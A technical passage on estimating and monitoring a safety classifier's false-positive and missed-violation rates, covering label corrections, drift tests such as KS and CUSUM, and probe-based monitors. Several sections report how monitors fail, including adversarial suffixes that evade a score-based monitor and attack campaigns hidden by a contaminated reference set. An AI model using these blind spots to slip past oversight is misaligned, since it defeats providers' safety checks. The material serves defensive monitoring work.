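This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example it gives

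(0.118% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.02%

which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight mistake about f ruins the result.

| Assumed false positive rate of the labeller | Corrected violation rate | Misses per day | FNR of the safety layer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.09% | 0.031% | 311 | 28% |
| 0.10% (true) | 0.020% | 200 | 20% |
| 0.11% | 0.009% | 89 | 10% |
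| 0.12% | below zero | impossible | impossible |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in f halves the estimated FNR. To measure f that precisely with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 384,000 allowed requests by hand. A random sample of that size would contain about 77 real misses, so the hand labels could be used to estimate the FNR without the correction.

Mistakes about sensitivity affect the estimate much less. If the auditor assumed 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.020% to 0.023%. Most of the requests checked should therefore be permitted ones. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a ratio of about 85 permitted requests to each violating one in this example.

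### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the machine's result without estimating r and f separately. The machine labels a large sample, and people label a random subset of the same traffic. The auditor then subtracts the machine's average error in the subset from its overall rate:

θ = machine rate in the large sample − (machine rate in the subset − human rate in the subset)

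Suppose a model labels a month of blocked requests and marks 50.3% as violations. People then label 300 of the same requests and find 157 violations, while the model found 148 in those 300. The model's rate is therefore 3 points too low, and adding them gives a corrected precision of 53.3%.

PPI++, a refinement, multiplies the machine's contribution by a number λ (lambda), chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

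θ = human rate in the subset + λ × (machine rate in the large sample − machine rate in the subset)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The table compares the methods in the running example, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that machine labels are practically unlimited and that the items for human labelling are sampled at random. For blocked requests, which are harder to judge, the machine has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

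| Method | Blocked: 95% margin on precision, 300 human labels | Allowed: standard error on the 200 misses, 5,000 human labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels only | ±5.6 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.5 points | about 500 |
| PPI | ±3.1 points | about 450 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points | about 186 |

Machine labels help a lot with blocked requests, where PPI++ with 300 human labels is as precise as more than 1,000 human labels alone. For allowed requests, Rogan–Gladen and PPI are less precise than human labels alone, because the machine's false alarms add more noise than its correct labels remove. PPI++ avoids this by reducing λ, the weight on the machine labels, to about 0.15, but then it improves little on human labels alone. In practice it might not improve on them at all, since 5,000 random allowed requests contain about one violation from which to estimate λ.

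Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen whenever the human-labelled subset is a random sample of the traffic under study. PPI gives biased results if violations are more or less common in the human-labelled set than in that traffic. Suppose half the examples in a gold set violate the policy. The example labeller misses a tenth of violations, so its rate on this set is 4.95 points too low. PPI would add those 4.95 points to the labeller's 0.118% rate for allowed requests, giving an estimate that 5.1% of allowed requests violate the policy.

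Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works in this case, provided the labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in the gold set and in live traffic. That is a strong assumption here, because violations among allowed requests have already got past the safety layer and are probably harder to recognise than typical gold examples.

### Having people confirm every machine positive

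For allowed traffic, a simpler and better method is to have the model label a large random sample and have people check every request it marks as a violation. This removes the model's false alarms, so nobody needs to know how common they are.

In a random sample of 100,000 allowed requests, the example labeller would flag about 118. People would confirm about 18 of these as violations and reject about 100. Scaling the 18 up to all allowed requests gives about 180 misses a day. Because the labeller recognises 90% of violations, we divide by 0.9 to get an estimate of 200, with a standard error of about 47. That is half the standard error of the best score-band design, which required 5,000 human labels. The two methods also work well together, because the model can label a large sample from each score band.

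Reviewers should not know which requests the model has flagged, or they may agree with it for that reason, as people did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Adding about as many unflagged requests to the queue hides which ones were flagged and keeps the total under 250.

The weak point is the labeller's sensitivity. If it recognises only 60% of the violations that get past the safety layer, people will confirm 120 misses a day. Dividing by the assumed sensitivity of 0.9 gives 133 misses and an FNR of 14%, when the true FNR is 20%. The confirmed count is therefore best reported as a minimum, next to the adjusted estimate. An auditor can check sensitivity by having people label unflagged requests from the high-score band, where misses are most common, and by running the labeller on reworded versions of misses from earlier audits.

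### When the automated check flags nothing

No correction can help if the automated check never flags a problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judged the agent's test conversations, and a separate gate marked each one as a pass or a fail. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as items in the cart that the customer had not ordered.

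When p = 0, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero or negative, so the corrected defect rate is at most zero. A service with no defects and one with many could both produce this result, and only independent human labels can distinguish them.

The cause was mostly the design of the labelling system rather than poor judgement by the model. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these were counted as failures. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. The scoring sheet also had no category for mistakes in the order itself, so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". An auditor can catch a fault like this by putting a few known violations through the entire labelling system and checking that each one appears in the final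 count.

All the data come from one company's agent for one brand. The test conversations were computer-generated and skewed towards complicated orders. A single analyst reviewed the batch with the 23 defects, most of which were service errors, not safety violations. The exact catch rate may therefore not apply elsewhere, but the point about a check that always returns zero still holds because it follows from the algebra.

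Human reviewers missed defects too. When two people independently labelled 80 other conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61.

### How well the corrections work in tests

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction in simulations with 1,000 machine labels, 200 human labels and a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Their 95% confidence intervals, which allow for uncertainty in both sets of labels, contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected machine rate almost never did. On real comparisons of chatbot answers, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

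An interval can reliably contain the true share and still be too wide to be useful. In tests by Chen and colleagues on similar data, with 41 to 49 human labels, Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true share but spanned 76 to 96 percentage points. PPI++ intervals spanned 27 to 30 points and contained the true share about as often as intended.

Reusing a correction in a new setting can be worse than not correcting. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' accuracy on biology questions, where the first model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge recognised the second model's errors much more reliably. Rogan–Gladen with one set of error rates for both models put the first model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ correctly put the first model ahead, but by about 15 points, with an interval that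 excluded the true value. An auditor takes the same risk by using one old estimate of the labeller's error rates to compare two months, or traffic before and after a model update.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) as a warning sign, because corrections become unstable when J is close to zero. This is good advice when violations are common, but when they are rare, a high J doesn't guarantee a reliable correction. The labeller in the running example has an excellent J of 0.90, and the correction still fails if f is off by 0.01 points.

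Newer methods choose which items people should label as results come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds intervals that stay valid even if the auditor checks the result after every label and stops once it is precise enough. On news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 742 for the best alternative, and its intervals maintained the intended 95% coverage. However, 55% of the headlines were misinformation, which is close to the share of violations among blocked requests in the running example but far from the share among allowed ones. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a model pick the next item to label. They found that their original formula sometimes understated the uncertainty when labels were few, so they added a correction that widens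 the intervals.

None of these results covers a violation rate near 0.02%, so the intervals remain largely untested on allowed traffic.

### Pinterest's rules for correcting and checking

Pinterest normally reports its labeller's uncorrected violation rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeller's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported violation rate, or when the gap between machine and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect.

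In the running example, the false positive rate of 5% for blocked requests is almost exactly a tenth of the reported 50.3%, so the case is borderline. For allowed requests, the false positive rate of 0.1% is 85% of the reported 0.118%, far over the limit. The rule is a good warning that the raw rate is unreliable. But when the ratio is as high as 85%, the correction is unreliable too, and it is better to have people confirm the positives.

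Pinterest measures its labeller against a gold set before launch and against refreshed gold sets afterwards. It also checks the labeller by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. The metric uses the same probability sample, and the same sampling weights apply to the reviewed part. The next table shows why this matters, using invented false positive rates for the labeller in each score band.

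| Score band | Permitted requests among those allowed | Labeller's false positive rate | Labels in the Neyman sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 949,980 | 0.05% | 3,283 |
| Middle | 44,940 | 0.8% | 1,237 |
| High | 3,380 | 5% | 480 |

The false positive rate is 0.10% across all allowed traffic but about 0.7% in the unweighted sample, where high-scoring requests are heavily overrepresented. Putting 0.7% into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative number of violations. A gold set full of difficult cases would cause the same problem.

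Dobi and colleagues also report that when experts review the labeller's false positives at Pinterest, they rarely find harmless posts and usually find material close to the policy line. Pinterest uses these cases to improve the labeller's instructions. A safety team can likewise add its own false positives of this kind to the borderline examples in its policy.

### When the labeller changes

Labeller drift can shift measured precision by several points, and it distorts estimates from allowed traffic even more. If the example labeller's false positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.15%, the number of apparent misses would rise from 1,178 to 1,677 a day with no additional violations, and the safety layer would appear to be failing.

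The most obvious cause of a shift in labels is an update to the labelling model. Pinterest uses fixed model versions where it can and tests each new version on the gold set before using it. Changes to the prompt or the policy can also shift labels, so Pinterest records their versions too and sometimes relabels old samples under the new rules to keep the figures comparable. Staff turnover can shift human labels.

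Relabelling a fixed set of old requests every month directly tests whether the labelling has changed, because the requests stay the same. A gold set of a few hundred examples is too small, since a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.15% would add less than one false alarm. The set needs tens of thousands of past allowed requests, which a language model can relabel cheaply. People then only need to read the requests whose label has changed. Request text is usually deleted after 30 days, so the provider has to arrange beforehand to keep it.

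Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, day-to-day variation in measurements came less from sampling error than from inconsistent labelling and changes in what people posted. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the labeller has started to read the policy differently.

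## Detecting change in scores, block rates and error rates

An error rate describes a safety layer over one period, so to detect a change, the provider has to compare periods and decide which differences are too large to be chance. Some comparisons use only the scores and verdicts logged for every request, while others need fresh labels. Comparisons without fresh labels are faster and much cheaper, but they can leave a rise in missed violations completely undetected.

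### What the block rate shows

The example service blocks 1,500 of its million requests a day. If blocks were independent, chance alone would give the daily count a standard deviation of √1,500, or about 39. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below about 1,384 blocks or above 1,616, and would give a false alarm about once a year.

Real traffic varies more than this. Blocks cluster because a blocked user often tries again, and if blocks always came in pairs, the standard deviation would be about 55. Weekends, exam seasons and news events also change the count. The provider should estimate normal variation from its own history, comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. It should also track the block rate as well as the count, since 10% more traffic brings 150 more blocks with no change in the safety layer.

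The next table shows how four invented situations would look on a chart of daily blocks.

| Situation | Blocks per day | Precision | FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal day | 1,500 | 53% | 20% |
| 200 new violating requests, all allowed | 1,500 | 53% | 33% |
| Classifier misses 100 more violations and wrongly blocks 100 more permitted requests | 1,500 | 47% | 30% |
| News event adds 200 wrong blocks | 1,700 | 47% | 20% |

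The alarm goes off only in the last case, where the layer catches as many violations as before. The count does not change in the two cases where the layer misses more violations.

The block rate is still worth watching because it quickly reveals broken software and bad releases. If nothing else changes, it can also show that the layer has stopped catching violations it used to catch. Losing 100 correct blocks a day lowers the daily count by only 2.6 standard deviations, but lowers the weekly count by nearly seven.

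In a cascade, the escalation rate and the share of failed checks are worth charting separately. With 55,000 escalations a day, chance variation is about 0.4%, so a 2% change would stand out if traffic were otherwise steady. Detecting a rise in failed checks usually doesn't require a statistical test.

### Comparing score distributions

Scores can change even when verdicts don't. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares all the scores in two samples, in these steps:

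1. Before monitoring starts, save a reference set of scores from normal traffic and freeze it.
2. Keep a window of the most recent scores, for example the last 100.
3. For every possible score x, find the share of reference scores at or below x and the share of window scores at or below x.
4. Take the largest difference between the two shares. This is the KS statistic, D.
5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold, then repeat when the next score arrives.

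For example, if 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.10 but only 65% of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.25. The test responds to any change in the distribution, including a change among the harmless scores.

Textbook thresholds assume a single comparison, but a sliding window makes a new one with every request, and each window overlaps heavily with the one before. Leong therefore set the threshold by simulation, running 50 streams of harmless prompts through the monitor, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those maxima. The method accounts for overlap and stream length, but with only 50 streams the threshold is noisy because it depends mostly on the two highest values.

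#### Leong's 800 runs

Leong tested this monitor on four classifiers and five kinds of shifted prompts: paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), harmful text inside long harmless documents, public jailbreaks, and prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. Each run was a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, and a separate harmless stream served as a control. Testing each combination with 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 runs.

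In 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on the control. In the other 106, it raised an alarm before the shift began, on the control, or both. None of these were missed shifts, because every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm. False alarm rates on the controls ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

With a window of 100, the alarm came on average 39.7 requests after the shift. The delay ranged from about 24 requests for public jailbreaks on a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a small text model) to 94 for Singlish prompts on Meta's Llama Guard 3.

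These figures are weak evidence of whether the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy, because the reference was entirely harmless and the shifted prompts were mostly harmful. A classifier that correctly scored every harmful prompt as harmful would also have set off the alarm. For the long documents, the test software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so in two-thirds of cases the classifiers received only the harmless wrapper.

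Violations that score like harmless requests are harder to detect. Leong also streamed 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa, and the monitor on DeBERTa's own scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The set is small and the runs reuse the same prompts, but the reason for the failure is general. The monitor uses only scores, and a successful attack on the classifier produces a low score.

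#### Calibrating on real traffic

Harmless traffic is also more varied than a test set. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included chat, code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mostly because of creative writing. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

The reference set should also be large. In another of the DeBERTa tests, shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of the stream. The KS monitor detected the shift in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores, and in all ten with 500. The larger reference was less noisy, which lowered the threshold from 0.292 to 0.187.

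The test is insensitive to rare events at any threshold. If a share q of the traffic changes and the rest stays the same, the true difference between the distributions is at most q. The 200 new violations in the example are 0.02% of traffic, so they can change D by at most 0.0002. Even with an unlimited reference set, a gap of that size would reach the threshold for a single comparison at the usual 5% level only if the window held about 46 million requests. That is 46 days of traffic, and harmless use would almost certainly shift D by more than 0.0002 in that time.

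### Adding up small changes

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test is better at finding small changes that last, because it carries evidence forward from one day to the next. For a daily count x, the provider keeps a running total:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − normal level − allowance)

The allowance is usually half the rise the provider most wants to detect. It pulls the total back towards zero on normal days, but after a lasting rise the total climbs until it crosses a threshold.

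The number of allowed requests in the high-score band is a good count to monitor, because missed violations are concentrated there. In the running example, this band holds 3,500 allowed requests a day, with a standard deviation of about 59. Suppose that from day 3 there are 200 new misses a day, spread over the score bands like the existing ones, so that 120 of them fall in the high band. The table uses an allowance of 30 (about half a standard deviation) and a threshold of 295 (five standard deviations).

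| Day | Allowed requests in the high band | Minus 3,530 | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,560 | +30 | 30 |
| 2 | 3,470 | −60 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,630 | +100 | 100 |
| 4 | 3,600 | +70 | 170 |
| 5 | 3,650 | +120 | 290 |
| 6 | 3,620 | +90 | 380 (alarm) |

No single day's count exceeds the ordinary three-standard-deviation limit of 3,677, but the CUSUM test detects the rise on its fourth day. If counts are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once in 930 days.

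Real counts are neither independent nor perfectly stable, so the provider should set the threshold by replaying past weeks, as with the KS test. The rise in the example is only 3.4% of the band, and similar growth in harmless chemistry questions would produce the same result. The test also can't detect the new misses in the low band. Still, it uses no labels and is far more sensitive than comparing all scores.

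Leong compared the tests by simulating streams in which a fixed share of requests came from the shifted distribution. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the shift in 80% of streams, while CUSUM needed only 4% and took about 930 requests. At a share of 12%, CUSUM detected the shift in every stream after an average of 88 requests, while the KS monitor detected it in 55% of streams after an average of 1,421. The simulation favored both tests, because the scores came from an invented bell-shaped distribution and each test started exactly when the shift did.

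It is also unclear how well CUSUM works on varied harmless traffic. In one of Leong's runs on the mixed traffic, its false alarm rate rose to 100%, but in another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. The paper does not explain the conflict, so a provider should test CUSUM on its own traffic before relying on it. For the example service, 4% of traffic would be 40,000 requests a day, or forty times its usual number of violations.

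### Tests that allow continuous checking

Running an ordinary test at the 5% level every day gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often anyone checks the data.

One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet. Suppose the provider wants to know whether the share of blocks that are wrong has risen above 47%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and after each labelled block multiplies the stake by

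1 + λ(x − 0.47)

where x is 1 for a wrong block and 0 for a correct one. The provider has to choose λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the label. With λ = 0.5, each wrong block multiplies the stake by 1.265 and each correct one by 0.765. If 47% of blocks are wrong, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. The provider raises an alarm at 20. If the true share of wrong blocks were 60%, this would take roughly 90 labels.

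*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies this kind of bet to error rates in changing data streams. The guarantee requires a correct baseline, but in practice the baseline is estimated. In Leong's simulations of a betting test on scores, with a nominal limit of 5%, false alarms occurred in 0.0% to 0.8% of streams when the baseline was known and in 1.0% to 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores. All of these rates are within the limit, but the margin is smaller with an estimated baseline. With the same reference scores, the betting test was slower on average than the KS monitor, with a delay of 35.7 requests compared with 27.5.

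Another approach, which Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022, compares two confidence limits. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe the rule as raising an alarm when

lower limit on the average error since launch > upper limit on the baseline error + tolerance

The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, so the provider can check it after every label. The tolerance prevents alarms about changes too small to matter. The baseline also needs many labels. At 95% confidence, a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the upper limit 7 percentage points above the measured error with 300 labels and 1.3 points above it with 9,000.

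Because this rule averages all errors since monitoring began, it detects late changes slowly. If 47% of blocks were wrong for 90 days and the share then jumped to 60%, the average would take another 27 days to reach 50%. The provider can restart the test every month or quarter, but must then divide the allowed false alarm rate among the restarts.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the need for human labels by combining them with machine labels through prediction-powered inference. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. At each step, the combined monitor received one true label and 15 cases labelled by another model. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. A monitor using only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined monitor did so at about step 500. When GPT-4.1 supplied the machine labels, the combined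 monitor raised its alarm at about step 450.

That is a useful but modest gain, and for a safety layer it applies mainly to blocked requests, where violations are common.

The paper's image-recognition test also included a label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. The label-free method raised no alarm in the period tested.

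### Estimating errors from the classifier's internal activity

Sandoval and Topcu try to estimate the error rate more closely without labelling live traffic. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, adds two probes to an existing classifier. One checks requests marked safe for missed violations, and the other checks requests marked unsafe for false blocks. Each probe uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate the chance that the classifier's verdict conflicts with the provider's policy.

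If the estimates are accurate, averaging them gives the two error rates. For example, 1,000 "safe" verdicts with an average 2% chance of being wrong should include about 20 misses. But the estimates rely on older labelled data for their accuracy, and drift can make them less accurate. The probes' calibration error in the paper was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, more than 50 times the false omission rate in the running example, so the averages would be useless as error rates at that prevalence.

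For each kind of verdict, the monitor counts how often the estimated chance that the verdict is correct falls below 50% and below 95%. A CUSUM test on each of the four counts looks for a lasting rise above its normal level. The monitor does not depend on the averages being right. To set the alarm thresholds, Sandoval and Topcu drew 4,000 simulated streams from the first 2,000 requests of clean traffic and adjusted all four thresholds together to keep false alarms within a chosen limit.

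#### Ten simulated campaigns

The detection test used Llama Guard 3 and ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, that were absent from the probes' training data. In each run, after 2,000 clean requests, the share of traffic from one category rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 requests. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten random seeds per category. The new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic at the time of the alarm, and the medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%.

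In every run, the first alarm correctly came from the "safe" verdicts, since these campaigns mostly caused missed violations. Sandoval and Topcu also built two campaigns from harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocked. The monitor detected both campaigns in all ten runs of each, at a median of 5.7%, and the first alarms came from the "unsafe" verdicts. The method's main advantage over a test on scores is that it can distinguish missed violations from false blocks.

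Its advantage in speed is less clear. A KS test on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median of 13.4%, and gave no false alarms in 90 clean runs, while the probes gave 14. Lowering a threshold produces earlier alarms but more false ones, so the two results may differ mainly because the thresholds were set differently. The probes' false alarms would also be a problem in practice. Each clean run covered about 19,000 requests, which the example service receives in 27 minutes, so the same settings on all its traffic could produce about eight false alarms a day.

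In the example service, a share of 11.5% would be 115,000 of the million daily requests. That is 115 times the usual number of violations and 575 times the 200 new misses at the start of this section. A coordinated attack on a small service might reach that share, but most new forms of misuse on a large service would not. The provider could apply the monitor to a narrower stream, such as one customer or the high-score band, where new violations would make up a larger share, though still only about 3.4% in the example's high band.

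Attacks can also go undetected because the reference traffic includes earlier ones. In a related experiment, Sandoval and Topcu updated the probes after each alarm and added the new category to the reference. Two later campaigns set off no alarm because the reference already contained so much harmful material that the campaigns did not change the counts. A provider that regularly refreshes its reference should also keep an older one and compare traffic against both.

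The method requires access to the classifier's internals, so it can't be used with most classifiers that a provider uses through an API. The tests also introduced one category at a time on a fixed schedule, and real drift is unlikely to be so orderly.

### The smallest change that labels can show

Labelled samples measure the error rates themselves, but each daily estimate is noisy. The minimum detectable change is the smallest real change that a comparison will find with a stated probability, usually 80%, at a stated false alarm rate, usually 5%. Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula, which for two periods of k days each is

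minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/k) × σ

Here σ is the standard error of one day's estimate, 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and 0.84 sets the detection probability. The table applies the formula to three labelling methods in the running example.

| Daily estimate | σ | Day against day | Week against week | 30 days against 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision (53%), 300 human labels | 2.9 points | 11 points | 4.3 points | 2.1 points |
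| Misses (200), 5,000 human labels by score band | 94 | 370 | 140 | 68 |
| Misses (200), 100,000 machine labels with human confirmation | 47 | 190 | 70 | 34 |

With 5,000 human labels a day, the provider would probably not notice 200 extra misses a day by comparing single days, but would very probably notice them by comparing weeks. The smallest change it could reliably detect from week to week is a rise from 200 to about 340 misses a day, which takes the FNR from 20% to 30%. The machine-labelled design halves the smallest detectable rise, as long as the labeller's ability to recognise violations stays the same.

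Pooling over weeks means the provider has to wait for a full week of data after the change, and it can hide short events in the average. An attack that added 400 misses a day for two days would raise the weekly average by 114, below the detectable minimum of 140. Running a CUSUM or sequential test on the daily estimates shortens the wait, although no test can make up for a lack of labels.

The formula assumes that days are independent. Topics and labelling habits carry over from one day to the next, so Dobi and colleagues treat the result as a best case and check it against past variation. For a seven-day average, correlation multiplies the variance by

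1 + 2 Σ (1 − ℓ/7) ρ_ℓ

where ρ_ℓ is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart and the sum runs from 1 to 6. If the correlation is 0.5 after one day and halves with each further day, the variance rises about 2.4 times. The minimum detectable rise from week to week would go from 140 misses to about 220.

At Pinterest, budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day give minimum detectable changes of 5% to 6.5% of the usual violation rate. In the example, 5,000 labels give a minimum detectable change of 70% of the usual miss rate. The example's figure is higher because it uses fewer labels and probably also because its violations are rarer, though Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential.

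Pinterest alerts an on-call employee when a weekly shift exceeds the minimum detectable change. A real change of exactly that size will measure smaller than it is about half the time, and the alert will then miss it. To reach the 80% detection rate used in the formula, the threshold has to be 1.96 standard errors of the difference, which is 70% of the minimum detectable change. Pinterest's stricter threshold cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5% per comparison, which is sensible for a team that watches many charts.

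### Watching many segments at once

An overall rate can hide a change in one language or customer group, but each extra chart adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing all 600 combinations of harm category, language, product and customer group weekly at the 5% level would produce about 30 false alarms a week.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests. It works even when segments overlap, as these do. With 600 tests, each one has to be significant at the 0.008% level, and the minimum detectable change in every segment grows by about 70%. If the provider instead tests the 22 categories, languages, products and groups without combining them, the increase is about 39%.

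The bigger problem is that each segment has few labels. Each daily sample of 300 includes only about 28 biologists' blocks, so the smallest detectable weekly change in the precision of those blocks is about 10 percentage points, or 14 with the correction for 22 segments. The overall figure is 4.3 points. It is therefore better to choose a few important segments in advance and sample them more heavily. The provider can still chart the others, but should treat an unusual value as a reason to collect more labels, not as an established change. For rare categories of harm, Dobi and colleagues suggest pooling results by week.

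Block rates and score counts need the same correction, but they suffer less from small segments because the log covers every request.

### Which alarms need labels

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared alarms that use labels with alarms that don't, on the same data. They trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. The classifier's average toxicity score and the share of comments it called toxic each changed by about 0.1 percentage points. Its uncertainty and the wording of the comments also stayed within their alarm limits. But the toxic comments it missed, as a share of all comments, rose by 1.23 percentage points, above the limit of 0.5. Two measures of attacks on identity groups, based on human annotations, also set off alarms.

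When Xin and colleagues applied a classifier to a very different dataset, with hate speech written to fool such systems, three of the four measures that don't need labels did raise alarms. This suggests that such alarms work for large shifts but not for subtle ones. However, Xin and colleagues set the alarm thresholds by hand, and other thresholds would have given different alarms. Their measure of missed toxicity can also rise just because toxic comments become more common, even if the FNR doesn't change.

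The table sets out what each alarm needs and what it can establish.

| Alarm | Labels needed | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, escalation and failure rates | None | Faults, bad releases, surges in blocked requests | New violations that the layer allows |
| KS test on scores | None | Changes in a large share of traffic | Rare changes, violations with low scores |
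| CUSUM on high-scoring allowed requests | None | Small, lasting rises in suspicious traffic | Violations with low scores |
| Error estimates from probes | Older labels to train the probes | Likely direction of a large rise in errors | Rare changes, errors the probes do not recognise |
| Precision trend | About 300 blocked requests a day | Changes in the share of wrong blocks | Missed violations |
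| FNR trend | Thousands of allowed requests a day | Changes in missed violations | Short or small changes |

The alarms in the first three rows can't establish that an error rate has changed, because any of them could also go off if harmless users began asking different questions. A provider can use these alarms to decide when to label extra requests, ideally within hours and from the period that set off the alarm. It also has to keep labelling a regular random sample when no alarm has gone off, because only that sample, among these sources, can reveal a rise in low-scoring misses.

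## Finding the cause of a change

An alarm shows only that a number has changed. The cause could be a broken log, a new release, different traffic, a different labeller, a rewritten policy or a classifier that now makes more mistakes. Checking for these in roughly that order makes sense because the first checks take little effort and the earlier causes can look like the later ones.

| Step | Possible cause | Main check | New labels needed? |
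|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging fault | Compare record counts with another system | No |
| 2 | Release or threshold edit | Match the start of the change to the version and threshold fields | No |
| 3 | Traffic mix | Compare rates within each group of users or topics | Only for error rates |
| 4 | Labeller | Label the same requests again | Yes |
| 5 | Policy text | Label the same requests under the old and new texts | Yes |
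| 6 | Accuracy | Compare errors on old and new requests with everything else fixed | Yes |

If the alarm came from block rates or scores, the analyst can skip step 4, because those figures don't use labels. The analyst should also keep looking after finding one cause, because a release and a news event can fall on the same day. Estimating the size of each effect helps to check whether together they account for the whole change.

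### Faults, releases and threshold edits

Suppose a fault drops a tenth of the allowed requests from the running example's log. The layer still blocks 1,500 requests a day, but the block rate appears to rise from 0.15% to 0.167%. Billing records, which count the same requests separately, would reveal the gap. The analyst should also look for a jump in failed checks and for thousands of requests with exactly the same score. Identical scores suggest that the software is filling in a default, as in Leong's tests of truncated monitors.

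A threshold edit is easy to confirm if the log holds raw scores. The analyst applies the old threshold to the new scores, and if the block rate returns to its old level, the edit caused the change.

When a change follows a release, the timing is the first evidence that the release caused it. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, discusses Guardian, the component of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that reviews the agent's actions. It reports that after an update to Guardian's prompt on 9 July 2026, Guardian began to treat ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft. The post is a weak source for the details and gives no false alarm rate, but it quotes OpenAI's release note of 13 July, which confirms that the company rolled back a "prompting regression". The rollback restored the earlier review policy, request format and tool behaviour together.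 If the false alarms stopped afterwards, that would suggest the release caused them, but not show which of the three changes was responsible.

A gradual rollout gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. If a random half of users get the new version on Monday, both halves face the same news and the same day of the week, so a difference between them almost certainly comes from the release.

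### When the traffic mix changes

In an invented example, separate from the running one, a service's safety layer blocks 0.05% of general requests and 0.95% of requests about computer security. Security requests then grow from 10% to 20% of traffic.

| Traffic | Block rate | Share before | Share after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General | 0.05% | 90% | 80% | 0.045% | 0.040% |
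| Security | 0.95% | 10% | 20% | 0.095% | 0.190% |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 0.14% | 0.23% |

The overall block rate rises by nearly two-thirds, from 0.14% to 0.23%, although the layer treats each kind of request exactly as before. At a million requests a day, that is 900 more blocks. Even though the classifier hasn't changed, the provider may want to act because the extra blocks affect users.

Usually the mix and the rates change together. An analyst can separate the two effects with this formula, where both sums run over the groups:

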